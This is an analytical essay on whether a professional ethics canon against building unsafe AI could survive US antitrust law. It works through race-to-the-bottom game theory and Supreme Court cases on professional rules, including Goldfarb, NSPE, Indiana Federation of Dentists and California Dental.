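# Professional safety standards for AI engineers and competition law

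## Why AI engineers might coordinate, and what competition law forbids

Doctors, lawyers, dentists and civil engineers belong to professional bodies, where individual practitioners set rules for members and can discipline those who break them. Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) might use such a body to commit to safe practice through an ethics code, a licence or a technical standard. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements among competitors, including agreements to withhold products, and a promise among rivals to withhold an unsafe product is on its face such an agreement. The question is whether engineers could adopt a common safety rule without breaking that law.

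Engineers have a practical reason to coordinate, because a developer that spends months testing a model may lose ground to one that does not. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". The companies also worry about competition law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that the prospect of an investigation can deter a cautious company from cooperating, even where the cooperation would survive a legal challenge. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025,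 they tested only publicly released ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

### The race as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how competition could reduce safety. Testing a system, curating its data and studying its likely effects on society all take time and money. If the first company to market earns the most, each company can get ahead by doing less of this work, which gives its rivals a reason to do less too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions relative to each other, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all the parties would do better if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

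A game with two developers makes the point precise. Each developer chooses to be careful or to rush. In the table, the first number is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If its rival rushes, the developer gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. So each developer rushes, whatever it expects the other to do, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by being careful.

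Suppose an outside party imposes a penalty *s* on any developer that rushes. Against a careful rival, rushing then yields 4 − *s* and care yields 3. Against a rushing rival, rushing yields 1 − *s* and care yields 0. Care is the better choice in both cases if *s* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, for example, both developers choose care, both get 3, and neither is penalised. If the enforcer catches only one offence in four, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect on a developer that weighs expected gains. If the penalty applies to only one of the developers, that developer takes care while its rival rushes, and it gets 0, which is less than it would get if neither were subject to any rule.

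Trust alone would not make care the better bet for developers. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. Care is the better bet when 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 3*p* > 3*p* + 1 and is never true. But suppose that customers or courts punish recklessness enough to cut the reward for rushing past a careful rival from 4 to 2. The condition becomes 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which holds whenever *p* is above one half, so enough trust in the rival now makes care the better bet. Askell and colleagues count trust among the factors that favour cooperation, together with changes to each of the four payoffs. A professional rule might help in both ways, by making rushing less rewarding and by giving each developer some reason to believe that the others will be careful too.

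The model is a simplification, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. They assume at least a moderate advantage to the first mover, though late entrants in many industries profit from the leader's research and mistakes. Real companies choose degrees of care, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept its word. They also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than a single-round model suggests. Drug companies generally do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for safety failures. In 2019 Askell and colleagues judged those pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex AI model is, which creates an information asymmetry, where the seller knows more than the buyer about quality or safety. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product, which economists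 call an externality.

The same table also describes a price war. If "be careful" is replaced with "charge a high price" and "rush" with "undercut", the sanction that kept two developers careful would hold a cartel together. Askell and colleagues distinguish the two cases by who gains when cooperation fails. A price war hurts the sellers and mostly benefits their customers, whereas a race on safety can leave both the companies and the public worse off. They also say that developers can cooperate on a minimum of safety and still compete on everything else. A competition authority reviewing an agreement among rivals has to work out whether it prevents a price war or a race on safety, and the rivals have every incentive to call it a safety agreement.

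### Codes, certificates, licences and standards

In a review of this literature summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum sort the proposed remedies into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community. Professional rules belong mainly to self-organisation, but they take several legal forms, and some rely on the power of the state.

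| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who imposes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics code | Members of a professional body | The body, whose rules members accept on joining | Censure, suspension or expulsion |
| Certification | People or firms that choose to seek the credential | A certifying organisation | Loss of the credential, though the holder may go on working |
| Licence | Everyone who wishes to practise or operate | The state, often through a board | Loss of the right to practise, and legal penalties for practising without it |
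| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or a contract requires compliance | A standard-setting organisation, which writes requirements for products or processes | Loss of the claim to conform, and whatever penalty the law or contract adds |
| Rules of a self-regulatory organisation | Firms in the industry that belong to it | The industry body, sometimes under government supervision | Penalties under its rules, or action by the supervising agency |

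A requirement to test whether a model can help attackers break into computer networks, and to do so before release, could be an ethics canon, a licence condition or a technical standard. An ethics canon is a single rule of conduct in a professional body's code, and fellow members could discipline an engineer who approved an untested release. If the requirement were a licence condition, breaching it could end the engineer's career. A technical standard would describe how to run the test, and customers or legislators would decide whether to require it. O'Keefe's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes a "safety canon", which forbids members of a professional body to build unsafe AI.

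A professional body can enforce a code without any help from the state. The Supreme Court case *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999) concerned a voluntary association of some 19,000 dentists, about three-quarters of those practising in California. Applicants had to submit their advertisements to local dental societies, which could refuse them membership if they would not withdraw or revise objectionable ones. Members who still refused after a hearing risked censure, suspension or expulsion. In the game, such a penalty deters only if the offender loses more from it than they gain from the offence. Experience with industry schemes suggests that outside backing helps. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry. Observers generally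 consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the central American rule on agreements between competitors, makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw most commerce, and the courts have never adopted one. The Supreme Court restated in *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018) that section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore prove that there was an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

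The Supreme Court considered what counts as an agreement in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams had formed a company to license their trademarks, and in 2000 they authorised it to grant exclusive licences. Reebok obtained the exclusive right to make team headwear for ten years, and American Needle, a rival cap maker, lost its licence and sued. The teams argued that they were a single enterprise when licensing their trademarks, and so could not conspire with one another. The Court unanimously disagreed. The test is whether the arrangement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests" and so deprives the market of independent centres of decision. The teams owned their trademarks separately and could have competed to license them, so the joint company's licensing decisions were concerted action. A chief executive who tells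 a subordinate what price to charge has not made an agreement in this sense, because only one centre of decision is involved.

For the same reason, section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone. Section 2 of the Act can, but only where the company monopolises a market or threatens to. The Supreme Court explained in *American Needle* that a wider rule would have judges reviewing almost every internal business decision and would deter firms from competitive conduct. Section 1 therefore does not apply to a developer that decides on its own to delay a model, however long the delay.

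This line is easy to cross. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead observes that a bare promise to stop competing might count as unilateral. But assistance presumably requires the other project's consent, and the charter refers to "case-by-case agreements". If OpenAI carried out the promise, a court might find that the two had agreed to restrict output.

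Whether an agreement is unreasonable depends first on which test the court applies. Under the per se rule, the court condemns the agreement without hearing any justification for it. In practice, courts apply this rule only to horizontal agreements (those between competitors at the same level of a market) of types that almost always reduce competition and output. The standard examples in the overview published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, are fixing prices, dividing markets and rigging bids. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, develop or sell less. Courts usually also apply the per se rule to group boycotts, in which competitors or practitioners jointly refuse to deal with someone.

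Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefit to competition. The Supreme Court described the procedure in *American Express* as a burden that passes back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof combines the defendant's market power with some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
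2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive justification, that is, a benefit that makes the market work better for buyers.
3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably have achieved the same benefit.

Plaintiffs can find the first step difficult. The federal government and several states sued American Express over contract terms that stopped shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards, and pointed to rising merchant fees. The Court held by five votes to four that this was insufficient, because card transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013 and the plaintiffs had not shown that the overall price of those transactions was above a competitive level. The case involved a vertical agreement, which is one between firms at different levels of distribution. Plaintiffs have an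 easier time against competitors who agree not to compete in some way, because the Court has sometimes accepted proof of actual harm in such cases without a precise definition of the market.

The "quick look" is an abbreviated form of the rule of reason that falls between these tests. A court may use it where someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that the arrangement would harm customers. The defendant must then offer evidence of benefits before the plaintiff has proved harm in detail. The Supreme Court's examples in *California Dental* included an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and a joint refusal by dentists to supply X-rays to insurers. The Court did not treat the Californian dentists' advertising rules the same way. It reasoned that patients find dental quality hard to judge, so limits on unverifiable claims might plausibly have helped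 competition, and the lower court should have examined the rules more closely before condemning them. The Court also warned that no bright line separates the tests, and that the amount of proof required varies with how obvious the harm is.

Several parties can bring cases over the same agreement. The Department of Justice can bring civil or criminal proceedings under the Sherman Act, and the FTC can pursue the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of residents. Private parties can also sue, and the FTC explains that they can recover triple damages and ask the court to prohibit the practice. The maximum criminal penalty is a fine of $100 million for a corporation, or a fine of $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual, though the fine can be higher if the gains or losses were larger. Although every Sherman Act violation is technically a felony,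 the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, an archived manual for prosecutors, reserves criminal charges for "naked" or per se offences.

### When a professional rule is an agreement

Courts treat a canon adopted by a professional body as an agreement among its members, even though the body is usually a single legal person. It is enough that members who would otherwise make their own decisions have accepted a common rule and a common penalty. In one of the precedents behind *American Needle*, mattress manufacturers controlled a company called Sealy, which licensed its trademark to them and assigned each a territory. The Supreme Court treated Sealy as the manufacturers' instrument and its rules as their agreement. In *American Needle*, the Court noted that it had taken the same approach to professional organisations, citing cases against associations of dentists, doctors, engineers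 and lawyers.

Non-profit status gives limited protection. In *California Dental* the Supreme Court held that the FTC has authority over a non-profit association that provides substantial economic benefits to profit-seeking members. The dentists' association lobbied for its members and arranged insurance and loans on good terms. The Court added that a body devoted solely to professional education might fall outside the FTC's authority, and it left open what other kinds of gain might count as members' "profit". A society of salaried engineers could try to use that open question to argue that the FTC has no authority over it. The argument would help little against other plaintiffs, because the limit comes from the FTC's statute and does not apply to suits under the Sherman Act.

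A more important difference between salaried engineers and dentists is what they sell. Dentists in private practice sell treatment directly, so a rule among them is a rule among sellers. An engineer at a frontier developer, one of the companies building the most capable AI models, sells labour to the company, which sells the model. If engineers at several companies adopted a safety canon on their own initiative, the parties to the agreement would be individuals who compete for jobs, and they would be withholding their work on certain projects. A plaintiff might call that a group boycott. If the companies drafted the canon, paid for the body and made membership a condition of employment, a court that followed the Sealy case could find a horizontal agreement between the developers to restrict output by holding back products. The defendants, the market and the likely test would differ between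 the two situations, even if the canon's wording were identical.

The two situations will sometimes be hard to tell apart. Axios reports that co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies are increasingly among those calling for a slowdown. A chief scientist who votes for a professional body's canon may also help decide which models their company releases, and a court would have to work out whether they voted as a member of the body or as an officer of the company.

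## How US courts judge a profession's ethics rules

Once a court has treated a professional rule as an agreement, it must decide whether the rule unreasonably restrains trade. Before 1975 it was unclear whether this question would arise for lawyers, doctors or engineers, because the Sherman Act covers "trade or commerce" and several older Supreme Court opinions had suggested in passing that practising a profession was neither. Since then, professional groups have asked the Court to uphold their rules in six leading cases and have lost five. The exception, a case about dentists' advertising, is the main reason to think that a safety canon might get a full hearing.

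### Minimum fees and footnote 17

In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), all eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court found that Virginia lawyers had fixed prices. The case began after a couple named Goldfarb agreed in 1971 to buy a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. Their lender required title insurance, which required a title examination that only a Virginia lawyer could lawfully carry out. The first lawyer they approached quoted 1% of the property's value, the fee recommended in the county bar association's minimum-fee schedule. Of the 36 other lawyers they wrote to, 19 replied, and none offered to charge less.

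The county association argued that its schedule was only advice. It had no formal power to enforce the fees, and the Virginia State Bar, which could start disciplinary proceedings, had never done so over a fee schedule. But the State Bar had issued an ethics opinion that presumed misconduct by any lawyer who habitually charged less than the schedule. The justices thought this prospect of discipline was enough to make the schedule a price floor. They added that even without the threat, lawyers would have had good reason to comply, because departing from professional norms could discredit them. On that reasoning, a code can restrain trade even if the body behind it rarely disciplines anyone.

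The association also argued that the Act did not apply to the professions, because they aim to serve the community, not to make a profit. The Court replied that examining a land title for money is commerce in the ordinary sense of the word. It noted that the State Bar had opened its 1962 report on fees by warning that lawyers were "committing economic suicide as a profession".

The decision left professional bodies some room. The Supreme Court said that a purely advisory fee schedule or a restraint compelled by the state would have raised a different question. The Court returned to state boards decades later, in a case about North Carolina's dentists. In footnote 17, the most promising passage for the professions, the justices wrote that it would be unrealistic to treat professions as "interchangeable with other business activities". They added that the professions' "public service aspect"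 might require a court to judge a particular practice differently, but did not say which practices.

### The engineers' safety defence

Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the most important precedent for defending a professional rule on grounds of safety. The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade them to give a client any price information that would allow a comparison before the client had chosen an engineer. The client was supposed to choose on reputation, then negotiate a fee, and turn to another engineer if the negotiation failed. An engineer whose client insisted on competing bids had to withdraw.

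The society argued that this canon protected the public. Good design requires expensive testing and calculation, and the society said an engineer who won a job with a low bid would be tempted to do less of it. The client might save a little on the fee but get a wasteful or dangerous structure. The argument has some force, since engineers' fees in the case came to about 5% of construction costs, while their work determined 50% to 80% of those costs. O'Keefe points out in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that the argument closely resembles the case for agreements against racing in AI.

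The trial judge had made no finding on whether bidding really led to dangerous work. The society said that he should have, and the Supreme Court held that he had no need to. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. The canon could protect safety only by keeping fees above the level that bidding would produce. If it had no effect on fees, it would not serve its purpose. So the defence confirmed the harm to competition.
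2. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes competition or suppresses it. Whether competition is good for the public is a different question, and Congress answered it when it passed the Act.
3. The Act rests on an assumption that buyers who can choose among rival offers will get better quality and safety as well as lower prices. There may be exceptions, but a court may not look for them.
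4. An exception for dangerous products would have no obvious limit. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if someone makes them badly.

The justices called the safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", but they did not say that the engineers were wrong about bidding. A client may sensibly decide not to choose by price, and an engineer acting alone may decline to quote a price before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to select engineers by a method much like the society's. Those are choices by individual buyers and sellers, or by the legislature, whereas the society had imposed one rule on every client, however simple the project or expert the buyer.

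Ethical norms could still be lawful if they helped "regulate and promote" competition. The Court noted in a footnote that judges had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety, as long as the restraints had no anticompetitive effect and were incidental to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. It also agreed with the appeals court that the society might seek permission for a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids.

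Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was unlawful but thought the majority had gone too far. He considered the ban badly overbroad because it stopped even a client who had given several engineers complete information from comparing their prices. He thought the Court could have condemned it for that reason alone, without suggesting that only benefits to competition could justify a profession's rule. Blackmun gave the example of a medical association's standards of minimum competence, which may reduce the number of doctors but may also be important to the profession's proper ordering. A safety canon would raise the same difficulty, since it too could restrict competition while serving another important purpose.

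The injunction barred the society from stating in any official opinion, policy or guideline that competitive bidding is unethical. Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point because he thought the First Amendment protected the society's right to publish that view, but the majority held that the order was a reasonable way to undo the violation. The society could still lobby the government. The society deleted the ban from its code, according to *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article in its magazine.

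### Doctors' fees and dentists' X-rays

The lawyers and the engineers had both kept prices up, but the doctors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) had agreed to cap their fees. About 1,750 doctors, roughly 70% of those practising in Maricopa County, belonged to a foundation whose members voted on the maximum fees they would accept from patients with certain insurance plans. They could charge these patients less, and could charge other patients whatever they liked. The foundation maintained that the scheme had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. Since the case had not yet gone to trial, the Court had to assume this was true.

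The Court condemned the scheme under the per se rule anyway, by four votes to three. It reasoned that a common ceiling pays skilled and unskilled doctors the same, may discourage newcomers, and can disguise uniform prices. Nor did the doctors need to set the ceiling, because an insurer could set its own fees and offer them to each doctor separately. Footnote 17 did not help the doctors, because they had not claimed that the ceiling improved the quality of care. They had claimed that it made an attractive insurance plan easier to sell, which any business might say. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that the plan coerced nobody, that seven insurers had joined it willingly, and that the majority had condemned it on an incomplete record.

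In the 1970s, insurers began to limit payment to the cheapest adequate treatment, and asked dentists for X-rays so they could check what a patient needed. Fewer than 100 Indiana dentists formed the Indiana Federation of Dentists to resist. They called it a union, hoping to avoid antitrust liability, and adopted a "work rule" against sending X-rays with insurance claims. The federation enlisted nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, and insurers in those areas could not get the X-rays they asked for. The FTC ordered the federation to stop. The federation defended its rule as a matter of quality of care. It argued that an X-ray alone is a poor basis for diagnosis, and that insurers who relied on one might refuse to pay for treatment the patient needed.

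In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order. It declined to use the per se rule, even though the policy resembled a group boycott. Courts had generally applied that rule to boycotts only when firms with market power cut off suppliers or customers to hurt a competitor, and the Court said it had been slow to condemn professional rules as illegal per se. This helps professional bodies, because it means that a joint refusal to supply something is not automatically illegal.

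The review was brief, however, because the dentists had agreed to withhold a service their customers wanted and could not show that this made the market work better. The FTC did not have to define the market precisely or prove that prices had risen, because it had shown that insurers could not get the X-rays they asked for. Even if the X-rays had been useless, the dentists could not decide for their customers that the X-rays were unnecessary.

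The Court rejected the quality-of-care defence on both legal and factual grounds. The defence repeated the engineers' legal mistake by assuming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. The federation had not shown that insurers' decisions had harmed any patient, and licensed dentists working for the insurers had to approve any refusal to pay. The Court also thought that competition for patients gave insurers reason to care about them. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* quotes the competition scholars Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin, who find this last point debatable. An insurer can increase its profits by misusing X-rays to refuse valid claims, and they suggest that the case might have been decided differently if people who were not dentists had made the decisions about claims.

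The federation also argued that Indiana law already forbade insurers' lay employees to evaluate X-rays. The Supreme Court answered that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it is unlawful. They have immunity only if the state actively supervises their conduct. So a profession cannot justify a boycott by saying it is enforcing a safety law.

### A boycott for a public purpose

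In Washington, D.C., about 100 private lawyers handled most of the less serious criminal cases for defendants who could not afford a lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 for other work. Bar groups had complained for years that this was too little, and in August 1983 the mayor told the lawyers that there was no money for an increase. They agreed to stop taking new cases on 6 September. About 90% of the lawyers who regularly took these cases kept to the agreement, and within ten days officials feared that the criminal courts would collapse. The city raised the rate to $35, and the lawyers went back to work.

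The administrative judge who first heard the FTC's case found that the lawyers had broken the law, but recommended dismissing the complaint because there was "no harm done". The judge reasoned that better pay would attract more lawyers, reduce their caseloads and improve the defence of poor people. The FTC found instead that the old rates had attracted enough lawyers and that the boycott would cost the city another $4 million to $5 million a year, about as much as the city had paid in fees in 1982.

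In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a boycott by lawyers was a naked restraint of price and output, and that its social justifications did not make it any less unlawful. The lawyers also relied on the First Amendment and on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), in which the Court had protected a civil rights boycott. The Court distinguished that case because the lawyers wanted an economic advantage for themselves. It also held that a political message did not protect their boycott from liability, since every joint refusal to deal expresses something. Three justices dissented in part.

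Practitioners who withheld their work and gained nothing by it would be better placed to invoke the civil rights case, though how much better is uncertain. The Court did not hold that every unselfish boycott is lawful, and a plaintiff would look hard for some benefit to the participants, such as higher pay for the work they still accepted or protection from rivals.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

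The dentists in *California Dental* (1999) were more successful at the Supreme Court. Their association's code restricted promises of low prices, among other advertising claims, and the FTC had condemned the restrictions after a quick look. The Court decided, by five votes to four, that the restrictions needed closer examination. It explained, in passages that *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* quotes, that patients know far less than dentists about what they are buying. If a filling fails, they may be unable to tell whether the dentist did a bad job or they bit on "a very tough walnut". They also find it difficult to compare packages of treatment, so a misleading advertisement can do more damage than it would in an ordinary market. The Court said the restrictions "might plausibly be thought to have a net procompetitive effect", or perhaps no effect on competition.

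Both groups limited what clients could learn about prices, but the dentists got a fuller hearing than the engineers because their limits were meant to serve a different purpose. The engineers wanted to stop clients from comparing prices because they thought clients who did so might choose badly. The dentists said that their rules removed misleading claims so that patients could compare dentists better. A court can accept the dentists' argument without doubting that competition is good for patients.

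The justices sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit appeals court without ruling that the advertising rules were lawful. In 2000, the appeals court reviewed the evidence under the rule of reason, concluded that the FTC had failed to prove that the rules harmed competition overall, and told the agency to dismiss its complaint. The dentists won because the FTC had too little proof, and nobody had established that the rules made patients better informed.

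In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court again considered social aims, this time outside the professions. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited the education-related benefits that colleges could offer their athletes. It asked for lenient treatment, arguing that it was preserving amateurism as part of higher education. The justices unanimously refused. NSPE notes that they relied on the engineers' case for the principle that anyone who wants an exception to the Sherman Act should ask Congress for one. The trial court had given amateurism some weight, not as a good in itself but because some viewers might prefer college sport to differ from professional sport.

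### The resulting test

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* draws three conditions from these cases. A restraint that courts would otherwise condemn per se can receive review under the rule of reason if a professional body issues it, if it does not directly affect price or the level of output, and if it seeks to correct a market failure such as information asymmetry. A court applying this doctrine would ask roughly the following questions:

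1. Does the rule directly set what members charge or how much they supply? If so, the court will condemn it quickly, and a good public purpose will not save it.
2. If not, could the rule plausibly help buyers who cannot judge what they are getting? If so, the plaintiff must prove with evidence that the rule harms competition.
3. If the plaintiff proves this, do the benefits to buyers outweigh the harm, and could a narrower rule have achieved them?

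The engineers' code shows that the outcome depends heavily on how a rule is drafted. A minimum fee fails at the first question, and a ban on bids fails almost as quickly because it hides prices from every client. A rule that each bid must state which tests it includes would probably reach the later questions, since it gives clients information and leaves them free to choose the cheapest offer. Lower courts have also applied the rule of reason to some medical ethics rules, including, in *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, a rule against associating with chiropractors. In 1986 a federal trial court in Illinois limited this treatment to rules that on their face set standards of care without reference to the professionals' economic interests.

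When clients cannot judge the quality of work, excluding careless work can benefit them even if it raises the price. Suppose that careful work costs an engineer 80 and is worth 100 to a client, while careless work costs 40 and is worth 50. If clients cannot tell the two apart and half the engineers are careful, a client will pay at most 75, the average value. Careful engineers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, and clients who realise this will pay no more than 50. If competition then drives the price down to cost, clients pay 40 for careless work and gain 10. If the profession manages to exclude careless work, the price rises to 80, but clients gain 20. A court applying the rule of reason can recognise that benefit.

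The result changes if the danger falls on other people. Suppose clients can judge the work perfectly, and careless work is worth 90 to them but does 70 of damage to the neighbours. Careful work still costs 80, is worth 100 and harms nobody. If clients pay cost price, they gain 50 from careless work and only 20 from careful work, so they choose careless work. After subtracting the neighbours' losses, careless work produces a net loss of 20, while careful work produces a net gain of 20. A ban on careless work would make everyone together 40 better off for each job, but the client 30 worse off. Under the engineers' precedent, the court would count the client's loss and ignore the neighbours' gain, because courts applying this doctrine count safety when buyers want it and cannot verify it, but do not count the protection of outsiders by itself.

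### Disputed readings

Lawyers disagree about which test the Court applied to the engineers. NSPE reads the decision as a per se ruling, in which the justices refused to weigh any justification. But in the Indiana case, the Court cited the decision as an example of its reluctance to condemn professional rules per se. The 1978 opinion gives some support to both readings. In it, the Court called the ban unlawful on its face, but also explained at length why the rule of reason does not allow the safety defence. The engineers lose under either test, but the choice of test could matter a great deal to another profession with evidence that its rule helps competition.

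Readers disagree about how much the dentists won in *California Dental* (1999). Some took the decision to mean that the government must now prove a complete case against every restraint that is not plainly a per se offence. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory for Dentists in Supreme Court Has Limited Significance* rejects this interpretation. Courts can still condemn some restraints without proof of market power, as they did in *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, and the majority in *California Dental* said that closer review need not mean a full examination of the market. The narrower reading seems better, since the Court also made the amount of proof depend on how obvious the harm is.

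Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that courts would accept an argument that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. He allows that frontier AI may be different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic, diffuse and borne largely by people who are not party to any transaction. If so, a court might be more charitable towards a monitored agreement. But under the precedents, courts do not consider harm to outsiders, and the Supreme Court had drugs and aircraft parts in mind when it refused an exception for dangerous goods. To treat frontier AI differently, the Court would have to distinguish or narrow its own reasoning.

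The meaning of "output" may matter more than the points above. O'Keefe argues in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that the doctrine is aimed at agreements to supply less of something, which raise its price and so benefit the sellers. Sellers who agree to supply none of it cannot profit from it in this way, though they may profit from whatever customers buy instead. The Indiana dentists agreed to send no X-rays with claims, and the Court still treated their policy as an agreement to withhold something that customers wanted. Because the Court applied the rule of reason, the case does not make a complete refusal illegal per se, but it does suggest that a profession that refuses to supply a product will need to show how the refusal helps the people who want to buy it.

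## The argument for an ethics rule against building unsafe AI

The leading cases on professional rules concerned fees, bids, advertisements and X-rays. In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a working paper from September 2021, Cullen O'Keefe applies them to a hypothetical rule for AI engineers. The engineers would agree not to produce unsafe AI, and would write the promise into the ethics code of a new or existing professional body. O'Keefe leaves "unsafe" undefined because people disagree so much about its meaning. The argument runs as follows:

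1. Engineering is a learned profession, so AI engineers can claim the treatment that courts give to professional self-regulation.
2. The rule keeps a defective product off the market. It does not directly set a price or a level of output.
3. AI engineers know much better than their clients whether a system is safe, so the rule corrects an information asymmetry.
4. The engineers arguably have no financial interest in the rule, which makes harm to competition less likely.
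5. A court should therefore follow *California Dental* and judge the rule under the rule of reason.

O'Keefe claims only that the engineers have a "colorable argument" for rule-of-reason review, meaning one plausible enough for a court to take seriously. O'Keefe does not argue that they would clearly win, that the rule would be legal, or that it would survive such review. Such review would still help the engineers, because under the per se rule they could not offer any evidence about safety. But a defendant can get rule-of-reason review and still lose. The American Medical Association escaped the per se rule in 1983, in a suit by chiropractors over its ban on associating with them, but the Seventh Circuit upheld a ruling against it in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990).

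The engineers' position may be better on one point than O'Keefe suggests. O'Keefe puts the burden on the defendants to show that the rule's benefits outweigh its harms, but the plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition. The FTC failed to prove this against the Californian dentists.

### Whether AI engineers are a profession

The Supreme Court called engineering a learned profession in the case about competitive bidding, though O'Keefe acknowledges that the case did not involve computer engineers. In malpractice cases, however, American courts have almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the same professional standards as doctors and lawyers, according to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*. This matters because juries in those cases judge professionals by the customs of their field and everyone else by what the jury thinks reasonable.

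*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) proposes three conditions for the law to treat an occupation as a profession. Its members must exercise subjective judgement because the field is an inexact art, those judgements must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and the work must fulfil a vital social function. People who train AI models partly meet the first condition. They choose the learning algorithm, its initial settings and some of the data largely by custom and trial and error, but much of their other work is menial or follows established mathematics. The risk of harm is clear. Choi doubted in 2024 that AI services were essential yet, and compared them to early air travel, for which the law imposed liability without proof of fault. That doubt is probably less justified now that more people rely on AI. Choi also asks whether an occupation deserves to govern itself when many of its most prominent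 leaders think self-government cannot work.

AI engineering also lacks most of a profession's institutions. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes the usual order in which these develop: degree programmes, then associations with codes of conduct, and finally compulsory licences backed by discipline. AI has the degrees, though few of them require a course in safety or ethics. It also has some codes, including one from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that "expresses the conscience of the AI profession" and aims to "inspire and guide" its members. Sharma repeated the call for a licensed profession in an October 2026 interview, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026). A month earlier, the deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, had urged the industry to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026,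 *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). A plaintiff would quote both remarks as evidence that AI engineering is not yet a profession.

The engineers can reasonably reply that competition law does not favor a group merely for being a profession. The Court gave the Californian dentists a fuller hearing because patients cannot judge dental work, and it ruled against the Indiana dentists even though they were equally professional. Private associations that write product safety standards are not professions, yet they usually get rule-of-reason review. If AI engineers could prove that their clients cannot assess what they are buying, a court might give little weight to whether malpractice law treats them as professionals.

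The client is harder to identify. A dentist's client is the patient, but an AI engineer's client is normally an employer, which runs its own tests and can read the results. The employer's customers cannot judge the product, but they buy in a different market. The canon would therefore restrain competition among engineers for work, while its benefit would go to people buying AI. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) faced a similar mismatch, because the restraint fell on college athletes and the claimed benefit went to people who watch college sport. The justices weighed one against the other because the athletes had not objected to doing so, and left open whether a benefit in one market can justify a restraint in another.

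If the companies adopted the canon, the mismatch would disappear, because they sell directly to the buyers who need protection. But companies are not a profession, and they have an obvious financial interest in what their rivals release. Two of the argument's premises therefore depend on the canon applying to engineers, while a third would fit companies better.

### Whether refusing to build restricts output

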